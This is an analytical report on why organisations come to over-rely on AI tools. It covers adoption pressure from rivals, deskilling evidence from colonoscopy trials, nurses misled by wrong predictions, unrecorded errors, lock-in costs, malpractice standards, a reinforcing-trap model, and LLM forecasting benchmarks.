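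Firms may also look at how adopters are doing before they copy them. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) models firms that respond mainly to the visible success of adopters who outperform their peers. Copying successful adopters should make adoption a better sign of a tool's quality, provided the tool caused the success. But a firm that is already growing fast has more money to spend on AI, so its success may not come from the tool. Even when a tool does raise profits, it can do so in ways that don't reflect quality, as when an insurer's software refuses valid claims. The paper explains a mechanism and doesn't try to predict adoption in any real industry.

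### Fear of falling behind among buyers

In an IBM survey, many chief executives said that fear of missing out drove their investment in AI, even though returns had fallen short of expectations (reported in Mousicos, 2025, *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO*).

The clearest figures from a single profession come from medicine. Qventus' *Beyond the pilot* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 60 technology leaders at medium and large American health systems. In the survey, 94% said that delay in putting AI into operation would put them at a competitive disadvantage to other health systems, even though four out of five said they struggled to determine or measure the return on AI and only 4% had scaled it up with measurable outcomes. Matthew Anderson, a senior doctor at the Arizona health system HonorHealth, said there was no first-mover advantage but "there is a late mover disadvantage".

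Qventus, which sells AI to hospitals, worded some of its survey questions in ways that encouraged the answers it got. One asked whether leaders would wait 18 months for an AI feature from their medical records vendor or install another vendor's product within three months. Only 22% would wait, down from 52% on a similar question in 2025. But the question described the other vendor's product as proven and its return as guaranteed, and few real products come with either assurance. In the same survey, 53% complained that vendors weren't willing to guarantee returns or share the risk.

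Chief executives in other industries have personal reasons to adopt AI quickly. The World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026) reports that half of the chief executives in one survey believed their job security depended on integrating AI successfully that year. More than half of the other respondents thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of an inadequate AI strategy.

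However, the same surveys count against a simple version of Scharfstein and Stein's argument, because executives don't expect to be safe if their AI projects fail. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* reports that chief executives surveyed by the consultancy BCG estimated that 35% of their performance evaluation depended on returns from AI, while board members put it at 27%. In a poll of 900 chief executives for Dataiku, an AI software company, four in five worried that they could lose their jobs by the end of 2026 if their AI plans failed, according to Hale's *CEOs are staking their jobs on AI*. They may still be safer failing alongside everyone else than failing alone, but these surveys didn't measure that.

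Some of the pressure also comes from boards. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 625 chief executives and board members, and more than a third of the chief executives thought their boards overestimated AI's ability to replace human capabilities. Such an executive may buy an AI tool she wouldn't have chosen herself, because her board has read about a competitor's.

All of this evidence is about what people say they worry about, and most of it comes from companies that sell AI or advice about it. It is also too general to show whether law firms or banks buy AI for fear of their rivals. In defence, the Pentagon's strategy openly cites rivalry between states as a reason for speed, but a strategy document doesn't show why any particular purchase was made.

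Purchase records would be more convincing. If hospitals became more likely to buy a tool after a nearby competitor bought it, but not after a similar hospital 1,000 miles away did, the likely reason would be competition for business. If the distant purchase had just as much influence, hospitals would more likely be treating others' purchases as evidence that the tool works or as cover against blame. Publishing a good independent trial could help distinguish these two motives. Hospitals that had copied others because they assumed those hospitals had evidence should stop, while managers looking for cover would still have a reason to copy.

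### A panel of experts and a simulated market

Competition ranked near the top in a recent survey of experts on AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about.

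Experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics" at 3.49 out of 5 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, tying it with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score among 24 risks. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, but only about 7% if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

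But the definition covers AI developers and "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI, not two hospitals competing for patients. The study therefore offers only indirect support for the idea that competition pushes buyers into over-reliance. If developers release systems too early, buyers will face more choices like Eastside's and Westside's, where the tool on offer is under-tested.

The item closest to this report's subject, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked 20th for severity but eighth when each expert could pick three top concerns from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have captured everything the experts cared about. They also warn that their panelists were risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts and have no record of accurate forecasting.

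*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) studies buyers directly, using 300 simulated firms in 11 industries. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, made the firms' decisions. Over 300 simulated days, the firms chose whether to buy AI services from four vendors, using information about prices, recent accidents and what other firms were doing. In one version, they could also insure themselves against losses caused by AI.

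| Average of three runs | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |

The result makes sense because insurance removes one reason to hold back, so firms that see others adopting have less reason to resist the pressure to join them. But the bankruptcy figures are based on 13 firms in three runs against 4, and three runs are too few to rely much on the exact numbers.

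The larger problem is that the decisions came from a language model. Yuan and colleagues designed the firms to be open to influence from their peers, so imitation in the results partly reflects the design. When the model writes that its firm must not fall behind, it may be repeating claims from business articles in its training data. The researchers compared the model's behaviour with established theories and found the patterns they expected, but it could reproduce those patterns from human writing without deciding as a finance director would.

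The simulation also leaves out the effect that matters most for over-reliance, because it holds moral hazard constant. Its insured firms don't become more careless, but a real firm whose insurer pays for AI errors has less reason to check for them, unless the insurer raises the firm's premium or refuses to cover unchecked decisions.

### Tight budgets as a check

An organisation that wants to keep up with its rivals still has to find the money, and this is getting harder for American hospitals. A 2025 law known as HR 1, or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes almost $1 trillion in federal cuts over ten years, affecting subsidised private insurance and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Bruce (2026), in *HR 1 is changing how health systems buy AI*, reports that leaders at Mount Sinai, HonorHealth and other health systems now apply much stricter standards to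 AI purchases as the 2027 Medicaid cuts approach.

Other reports fit this account. HFMA, a hospital finance association, describes a survey of 101 hospital executives in which 41% planned to cut capital spending by at least a tenth in 2026 and 31% planned to increase it by that much. HLTH (2026) reports that 77% in the same survey called the expected return the most important factor in a purchase, up from 50% in 2023. Hospitals are also dropping some tools. HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) says that executives are deciding which tools earn enough to keep, and that Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, now offers AI features that can replace those of a separate vendor.

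Both pressures exist at HonorHealth. Anderson worries about moving late, while his colleague James Whitfill told Qventus that with the wrong bet on a technology "you can blow your entire margins". American hospitals had an average margin of 2.1% in 2024, down from 7.0% in 2019. At the 2024 margin, a hospital with $500 million in revenue keeps $10.5 million a year, so a failed $5 million project would use up nearly half of it.

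Some hospitals do wait to adopt AI. James Wellman, the chief information officer of a small hospital in upstate New York, says "We have been patient with our adoption of AI" in *Tech investments health systems are scrutinizing in 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review. But hospitals that are short of money may also buy a tool because it promises to replace expensive labour. *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI* (Heath, 2026) cites figures from the investment firm Menlo showing that spending on AI in health care more than doubled in a year to $3.7 billion. Budgets seem to affect which tools hospitals buy more than whether they buy any.

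Measuring an AI tool's returns is also a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. When Qventus asked how leaders measured the return on AI, 62% named revenue, 59% named hard savings and 49% named better outcomes for patients. To justify the investment, 74% needed a return within a year. A tool that cuts staff hours can produce that return in its first year. If it also misses early cancers, the hospital may not find out until patients come back years later with advanced disease, and some of them will go to a different hospital.

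## Why reliance becomes hard to reverse

A hospital that bought an AI tool to keep up with a neighbouring hospital may discover two years later that the tool isn't much good. By then its doctors may be out of practice at working without the tool, and it may have no record of many of the tool's mistakes. It may have let go the people who used to do the work, and its lawyers may think that ignoring the tool's advice is now riskier than following it. These changes happen at different speeds, and some are much easier to undo than others.

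### Skill

Deskilling means losing the ability to do or check a task unaided because a machine usually does it. People have long worried about it in medicine, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

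In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Towards the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations from the three months before installation with those on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation so that doctors had time to get used to the software.

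The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. When they worked without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

But other things changed that winter. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

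The fall was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for about 26 of those. The centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) also had the largest drop, 12 points. Perhaps the best doctors had the most skill to lose, but the same pattern would appear if some of them had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. Budzyń and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for the differences between centres.

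Two later studies found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

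| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases. This is reassuring but far from conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have relied on it. And a study that counts only polyps of 5 mm or more would miss a decline in detecting smaller ones. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, which suggests that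 the doctors were mainly missing less dangerous growths.

The other study comes from a single Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving. However, ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden some loss of skill. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group urged caution and noted that the doctors worked in rooms with and without AI throughout, which makes it hard to separate the AI's effects from skills the doctors picked up by using it.

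Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect would have faded once the AI was gone. That seems the most plausible way to reconcile the results, if the Polish effect was real. A doctor with 28 years' experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. She could easily get into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, and then search less actively on days when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that doctors become less motivated and less focused. A habit like this could form within weeks and disappear nearly as fast. A trainee who has always worked with the software and never learned to search without it is a harder case. The results from the less experienced Norwegian doctors don't show what would happen to such a trainee, because those doctors had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

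Some loss of skill may also be harmless. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They argue that a doctor who no longer has to scan every frame can pay more attention to exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter, much as people with calculators stopped practising long division. They think this becomes unsafe only if institutions let people lose the skills they need when the software is absent or wrong. Three of the Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

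The comparison with calculators depends on how good the software is. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies, which found that AI raised detection for doctors at every skill level. The study compared 42 veterans' health facilities that had received the devices with 97 control facilities. In many earlier trials, the same doctors worked with and without AI. If using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, such trials exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, AI seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% within the same months, but detection had been 28.4% before AI was introduced. Using separate control facilities would mostly avoid this problem. If the American gain holds up, many patients are better off with a doctor who relies on the software, provided the hospital can keep it running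 and notice when it goes wrong.

### Noticing the machine's mistakes

A hospital usually counts on its staff to report that a tool has become unreliable. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment that casts doubt on this. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Participants saw some cases without AI and others with an AI prediction of the risk of an emergency, AI notes highlighting important data, or both.

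Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong, but nurses who saw a misleading prediction consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Adding the explanatory notes to the prediction made no significant difference.

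These nurses performed worse as soon as they saw the prediction, so the cause was not a skill lost through months of disuse. Morey and colleagues concluded that participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong, and that laziness was not the cause. They also write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. So a hospital that kept everyone in practice could still have staff who don't notice the tool failing, and nobody would ask for its removal.

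On a real ward, a nurse has more chances to notice a wrong prediction. She can return an hour later and see that a "low-risk" patient has turned grey. The experiment tested mostly students, using written records and cases selected to include bad predictions, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often such errors would harm patients. It is better evidence that people can fail to spot a wrong prediction as they read it. What happens afterwards depends on whether anyone discovers the error.

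### Outcomes nobody sees

A court finds out when a released defendant commits a robbery, but it never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. If a risk tool recommends jail too often, the court therefore has no record of those mistakes.

The tool's record can improve even as the tool gets worse. In the invented example below, a court follows every recommendation for 1,000 defendants. A faulty update then makes the tool recommend jail for another 100, of whom 90 would have caused no trouble.

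| | Original tool | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 700 |
| Released, then arrested again | 80 | 70 |
| Jailed | 200 | 300 |
| Jailed, but would have caused no trouble | 120 | 210 |

The court can count everything except the last row. It sees ten fewer arrests and may credit the update. The rearrest rate among those released stays at 10%, so the court gets no warning there either. The number in jail has risen by half, which should prompt questions, but the increase alone doesn't show that the extra people were harmless.

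Refused treatment leaves a similar gap in the evidence. When an insurer's software recommends refusing a spinal injection and the clinician signs off, the patient may still be in pain six months later. But injections don't always work, so no one can tell from his records whether the refusal caused the bad outcome.

An error comes to light only if what people do next happens to test the prediction, so the kind of error that stays hidden varies. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) points out that a false alarm about cancer can be discovered quickly, when a surgeon operates and finds no tumour, whereas a missed cancer may take much longer to appear. But if doctors use chemotherapy instead of surgery, a false alarm can look like a cure, because the patient turns out to have no cancer and everyone credits the drugs.

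Overrides are one of the few sources of the missing information, because a judge who releases people against the tool's advice finds out how some of them behave. If judges override 10% of 1,000 recommendations to jail, the court learns about 100 people it would otherwise have locked up. If they override 1%, it learns about ten, and if they always comply, it learns nothing. Angelova and colleagues could not have compared bail judges with the algorithm in a city where every judge followed it.

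Once people always follow the advice, the organisation stops getting this information, and researchers can't recover it for past cases. The organisation can start collecting it again for future cases at any time by giving some people the option that the tool advises against. In bail, this would mean releasing some people whom the tool rates as dangerous, which few courts would do at random. It would be much easier in a dispute over spinal injections.

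Froomkin and colleagues worry about training a medical AI on records shaped by its own advice. Suppose the AI consistently misreads one set of symptoms and doctors everywhere treat patients accordingly. The records for those symptoms will then include only patients who had the wrong treatment, with no evidence that another would have worked better. If the next version is trained on these records, it will probably repeat the mistake. Doctors who still disagreed with the AI and sometimes treated patients differently would add the results of other treatments to the records, allowing a comparison.

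### The price of going back

An organisation that does find out its AI is poor may still keep it. Suppose an insurer employs 100 reviewers at $100,000 a year each (all figures here are invented). It buys software for $2 million a year and keeps 40 reviewers, so its annual bill falls from $10 million to $6 million. The software is worth buying if the additional errors cost the insurer less than $4 million a year in appeals and lost customers.

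Then the errors turn out to cost the insurer $5 million a year. It would not have bought the software if it had known this. But to go back, it has to recruit and train 60 reviewers, which at, say, $50,000 each comes to $3 million. Going back saves it $1 million a year, so the move takes three years to pay for itself. Managers who want a return within one year, as most of the hospital technology leaders in Qventus' survey did for AI, will keep the software unless its errors cost more than $7 million a year. When errors cost between $4 million and $7 million a year, the insurer keeps a system it would not choose if it were starting again, which economists call lock-in. The calculation leaves out errors that hurt only patients.

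The $3 million figure also depends on there being 60 people to hire. One insurer can poach reviewers from its competitors, but if they have all cut staff, it has to train new ones and run the old system in the meantime. In medicine, Froomkin and colleagues described one possible future in 2019 in which machines clearly outperform doctors and take over diagnosis. They expected that hospitals would then need fewer specialists in fields such as radiology, and that training places would shrink along with the jobs. An insurer can cut its reviewers in a month and might replace them within a year, but a country that stopped training radiologists would need many years to recover, and would need some remaining radiologists to teach the new ones.

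Michigan's unemployment agency paid to get rid of MiDAS, its automated fraud system. The contract to replace it was worth $78 million. Not all of that was the cost of reversing a mistake, since any computer system eventually needs replacing and a newer one may do more. Michigan also replaced MiDAS with a different system rather than going back to the way it had worked before.

### A worse system that keeps its lead

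Switching can be expensive even for an organisation that has kept all its staff, because a system often becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Its makers fix more faults, new employees already know how to use it, and other organisations send data in its format. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. The EH.net economic history article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway if connecting lines use the same one.

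The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a technology becomes locked in, first in a 1983 working paper and then in the article "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). His model has two kinds of buyer, each with a natural preference for one of two technologies. Buyers arrive in random order and choose whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, counting the benefit from earlier adopters.

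In an example with invented numbers, city and rural hospitals are equally common and choose between two AI systems, Alpha and Beta. Each earlier buyer of a system adds 1 to its value.

| | Value of Alpha with no other users | Value of Beta with no other users |
|---|---|---|
| City hospital | 10 | 8 |
| Rural hospital | 8 | 12 |

Beta is the better system on average, 10 against Alpha's 9. At first city hospitals buy Alpha and rural ones buy Beta. But if enough city hospitals happen to buy early to put Alpha five buyers ahead, the next rural hospital also finds Alpha worth more, because 8 plus 5 is more than 12. From then on every hospital buys Alpha, and its lead keeps growing. Beta needs a lead of three to win over the city hospitals in the same way. Each hospital buys the system that is worth more to it at the time, yet one system must eventually take the whole market, and the chance that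 it is Alpha, the worse one, is three in eight.

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, compares this to an island where cars have just arrived and drivers can use either side of the road. Once one side is well ahead, everyone uses it, but that doesn't mean it was the better side. Offering individual drivers a small incentive to switch would achieve nothing.

The subsidy needed to make the next rural hospital choose Beta also grows with Alpha's lead. It is a little over 1 when Alpha is five ahead and more than 16 when Alpha is 20 ahead. A government that waits for clear evidence before supporting the better system may no longer be able to afford the subsidy. Publishing the evidence wouldn't be enough either, because buyers in Arthur's model already know exactly what each system is worth to them, and Alpha has become the better choice for each buyer acting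 alone.

To keep the model simple, Arthur left out several things that weaken lock-in. In the model, nobody owns the technologies, so Beta's maker can't cut its price or offer to pay for the move. Buyers can't wait or agree to switch together. A newcomer can also win if it is good enough to outweigh the lead. For example, a system worth 40 to every hospital, regardless of how many others use it, would beat Alpha even if Alpha had 20 more users. With AI improving quickly, such newcomers may be fairly common. Hospitals could then change products, but they would still rely on AI.

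### When the law expects doctors to use the machine

The law could eventually make it risky, as well as expensive, to stop relying on machines. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue that it will, at least in the United States, once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. A doctor commits malpractice by falling below the standard of care, meaning the skill and judgement of a reasonably competent colleague. If a machine makes fewer errors at a reasonable price, a doctor who doesn't use it will fall below that standard. They compare such a machine to the MRI scanner, which costs millions of dollars but often can't safely be done without.

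Legal pressure on doctors to use the machine would probably build at different speeds in different states. In states that apply ordinary negligence rules to doctors, it would build as soon as the evidence for the machine was clear. In the shrinking number of states where doctors can defend themselves by pointing to what most colleagues do, it would stay weak until most doctors used the machine, and then become strong.

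Once the machine is the standard, overriding it also becomes "a terrible malpractice risk", they write, because the machine is more likely to be right. A doctor would still have to step in if the machine's diagnosis were plainly absurd. At this stage the law benefits patients, because they get the more accurate diagnosis. It becomes a problem if hospitals later employ fewer specialists, the records fill up with the machine's own decisions, and nobody can notice that the machine has got worse. Suppose the machine was wrong 5% of the time when it became the standard and is now wrong 10% of the time, while a good doctor is wrong 8% of the time. Patients would be better off with the doctor, but she would have to prove that before she could safely override the machine.

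English law seems less likely to go this way. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Since the 1997 case *Bolitho*, that practice must also be logically defensible. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) responds directly to Froomkin and colleagues, arguing that better average accuracy doesn't by itself create a duty to use an AI or follow its advice. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor with a particular patient. It may also do worse for a minority of patients while improving results overall.

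Berz thinks a duty to use an AI tool should arise only after regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE (which advises the English health service on treatments) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge where it works. A duty to follow a particular recommendation should also require that the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the AI made it.

These conditions would slow but not stop the change that Froomkin and colleagues predict. Once a tool meets them, Berz expects doctors to use it by default and to explain themselves if they don't. They would need evidence, for instance that the training data don't fit their patients, and not just "mere unease." The advantage of Berz's approach is that this duty can be reversed. If NICE withdrew its endorsement, the main reason for the duty would disappear, and no doctor would have to win a lawsuit first. Withdrawing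 the endorsement would help less if using the tool had already become customary, though Berz thinks most areas of medicine are far from that point.

Her article argues for how English courts should apply existing principles, and it doesn't settle US law. The mock-juror experiments suggest that American jurors already punish a radiologist more when an AI caught what she missed, which gives Froomkin and colleagues some support. But their prediction depends on the machine being demonstrably better, and researchers still dispute this even in colonoscopy, where they have run many trials. An analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues found no gain for experienced doctors and cite other real-world studies that have questioned the effect. So a patient's lawyer would have trouble showing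 that a competent doctor had to use the software.

Professional bodies have concentrated on teaching doctors to use AI safely. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling in its 2019 guidelines, as Budzyń and colleagues note, and has since published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. For now, then, the legal standard of care is the least developed of the pressures against going back to working without AI. It could become one of the hardest to remove, because a hospital can't change that standard on its own the way it can hire staff.

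### Organisations that did go back

Reliance can be reversed. All 13 doctors in the Norwegian trial gave up their software, and the study found no significant drop in what they detected. But stopping was easy for them because the researchers had planned the removal from the start, the doctors kept their jobs and caseload, and each phase lasted only months.

A hospital that drops an AI product because its records system now has a similar feature still relies on AI just as much. Australia went further with Robodebt and, after years of criticism, stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone. The government could work out whom to repay because it had a record of every debt and payment. An insurer that wanted to make amends for wrongful refusals would know which patients it had turned down, but could not tell which of them the treatment would have helped.

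## Whether the pressures reinforce one another

When an insurer buys software and then cuts its reviewing staff, the remaining clinicians have less time for each file. They then override the software less often, so managers see fewer disagreements and may decide it is safe to cut more staff. This is a feedback loop, in which each cut can make the next more likely. The evidence for several of these steps comes from different organisations, and none of it traces the whole loop within one.

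naviHealth may have gone through a loop of this kind before it tightened its target for matching the algorithm's projections from 3% to 1%. When staff have to match a projection, actual stays come out close to it, and the algorithm looks accurate whatever the patients needed. A manager reading those figures could easily think a tighter target was harmless. It is only a guess that anyone at naviHealth reasoned this way.

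Pilditch, who also drew up the list of seven organisational incentives, gives the most detailed account of such loops. He describes a "reasoning under uncertainty trap" in how governments and companies use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for strategy and policy.

### The trap, step by step

In the central process, people use AI for questions it handles badly, and the resulting errors cause harm. If nothing else changed, doubling the use would double the harm. Pilditch argues that the harm grows faster than that because of seven other factors, several of which strengthen one another.

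His example is Organisation A, a government unit that forecasts world politics in order to advise on policy. Its problems are opaque because the analysts lack reliable data, any shock can upset a forecast, and they rarely get clear feedback when they are wrong. So they are tempted to ask an LLM. A few policymakers receive forecasts that seem plausible and that nothing contradicts, and they recommend the tool to colleagues. Their trust is misplaced because nobody has tested whether the tool is reliable. The slower human method of forecasting now looks like a waste of money, so the unit cuts it, and fewer people can tell a good forecast from a bad one.

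Meanwhile, developers release versions whose answers are more convincing but not necessarily more accurate. Analysts who had avoided the tool start using it, and other organisations adopt it for fear of falling behind. The growing number of users makes the tool seem more trustworthy.

When many organisations use the same adviser, their decisions become similar. Pilditch imagines the tool advising Organisation A and its counterpart in a neighbouring country to acquire the same piece of land. Neither will back down, and a conflict follows. Finally, the problems are linked. If the tool wrongly predicts a pandemic and recommends isolation, this runs down a food supply that depended on trade. The shortage makes the future harder to forecast and the unit's original problem harder to understand.

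| Factor | Direct effect on the central chain | Other factors it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque problems | More use, and errors that are harder to spot | Trust, weaker human ability, convincing AI, uptake |
| Misplaced trust | More use | Weaker human ability, convincing AI, uptake |
| Weaker human ability | More use, more errors | Trust, convincing AI, uptake |
| More convincing AI | More use, more errors | Trust, weaker human ability, uptake |
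| Wide uptake | More use | Trust, weaker human ability, similar decisions |
| Similar decisions | More errors, and costlier ones | Linked problems |
| Linked problems | Costlier errors | Opaque problems |

The land dispute doesn't fit the central chain very well, because neither country's advice has to contain an error, and the land may be worth having. The harm comes from both governments acting on the same good idea, so a more accurate AI would not prevent it unless it also took account of its advice to the other country.

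### How strong the links are

The evidence for the links is uneven. Some of it comes from medicine or online experiments, a long way from a government forecasting unit.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers raise confidence even when they are wrong | Supported by data | In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiment, access to an AI that was nearly always wrong roughly doubled people's confidence |
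| Opaque problems lead to misplaced trust | Plausible | Morey and colleagues' nurses did not reliably notice misleading predictions, but they were reviewing patients' records |
| Trust weakens human ability | Plausible | The colonoscopy studies disagree about deskilling |
| Weaker ability lets more errors through | Plausible | It follows only if people were catching errors before |
| Uptake by some leads others to adopt | Plausible | Executives report a fear of falling behind, but surveys don't show why they bought a particular tool |
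| Wide uptake makes decisions similar | Supported for the advice, plausible for the decisions | Different models often make the same mistakes, but people don't always follow them |
| Similar decisions make errors costlier | Plausible | It depends on whether the errors interact |
| Linked problems make forecasting harder | Conjectured | Pilditch offers examples but no measurements |
| The whole loop accelerates | Conjectured | Nobody knows how strong the links are |

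The last row matters most, because Pilditch offers a diagram and no fitted model, and the diagram would look the same whether a reinforcing loop levels off or accelerates. Suppose reliance on AI rises by 10 percentage points, and each rise increases trust enough to cause another rise half as large. Reliance then goes up by 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on, and levels off 20 points above where it started. If each rise instead causes one that is 1.2 times as large, the increases are 10, 12 and 14.4 points, and they keep growing until the organisation relies on AI for everything.

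He proposes quantitative modelling as future work, for example using system dynamics to track quantities such as the number of trained analysts and the rates at which they join and leave. He expects such models to rest mainly on people's judgement of which factors are connected, so even a good model might leave the strength of many links uncertain.

The loops he describes in the trap all reinforce themselves, but real organisations also have loops that reduce reliance. Visible errors or costs eventually reduced reliance on Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and some hospitals' AI tools. This check is weakest where errors stay hidden, so the trap describes strategic forecasting, or refused treatments that nobody appeals, better than work where mistakes soon become visible.

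### When more reliance still means fewer errors

An example with invented numbers shows how staff could miss more of an AI's errors even as the AI improves. An organisation makes 1,000 decisions a year. At first it relies on AI for 20% of them, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and staff catch half of its errors. The AI makes 20 errors, and staff miss 10. A few years later the organisation relies on AI for 80% of its decisions. The AI is now wrong only 5% of the time, but staff catch 10% of its errors. The AI makes 40 errors, and staff miss 36.

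That comparison leaves out the errors people make. They decided 800 cases in the first period and only 200 in the second. If people are wrong at a rate *h*, the total number of errors is

- 10 + 800 × *h* with 20% reliance
- 36 + 200 × *h* with 80% reliance.

The second total is smaller whenever *h* is above about 4.3% (26 ÷ 600).

| People's error rate | Total errors, 20% reliance | Total errors, 80% reliance |
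|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26 | 40 |
| 4.3% | About 45 | About 45 |
| 10% | 90 | 56 |
| 20% | 170 | 76 |

If people are wrong 10% of the time, greater reliance results in 34 fewer errors a year, even though more than three times as many AI errors get through. Deskilling would cancel this benefit only if it raised people's error rate in their remaining 200 cases from 10% to 27%, which would bring the total back to 90.

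The advantage shrinks, though, if an AI error does more harm than a human one, perhaps because many organisations make it at the same time. If people are wrong 10% of the time, the advantage disappears once an AI error does about 2.3 times as much harm as a human one.

If the organisation's staff still caught half of the AI's errors, they would miss only 20, and the total would fall from 56 to 40. So an organisation can be much better off than it was before and still be over-reliant, provided the extra checking costs less than the 16 errors it would prevent. People who defend a tool tend to compare 56 with 90, which shows how much the organisation has improved, while critics compare 56 with 40, which shows how much it could still improve.

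### How well AI forecasts in 2026

Organisation A would need to know how often its AI and its analysts are wrong. In 2024, Pilditch saw little evidence that LLMs reasoned well about uncertain futures, and he thought the limited evidence suggested they were worse at it than people. His assessment is now out of date for clearly worded questions about the near future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares how well AI systems and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, estimate the probabilities of future events. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best LLM tested had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The institute's *AI models have likely reached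 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives more recent scores on an index where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the result of answering "50%" every time. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and LLMs without special tuning a little over 61. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would match the superforecasters, so even the best forecasters are far from certain.

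There are two good objections to the claim of parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the argument.) The institute adjusts for question difficulty but accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

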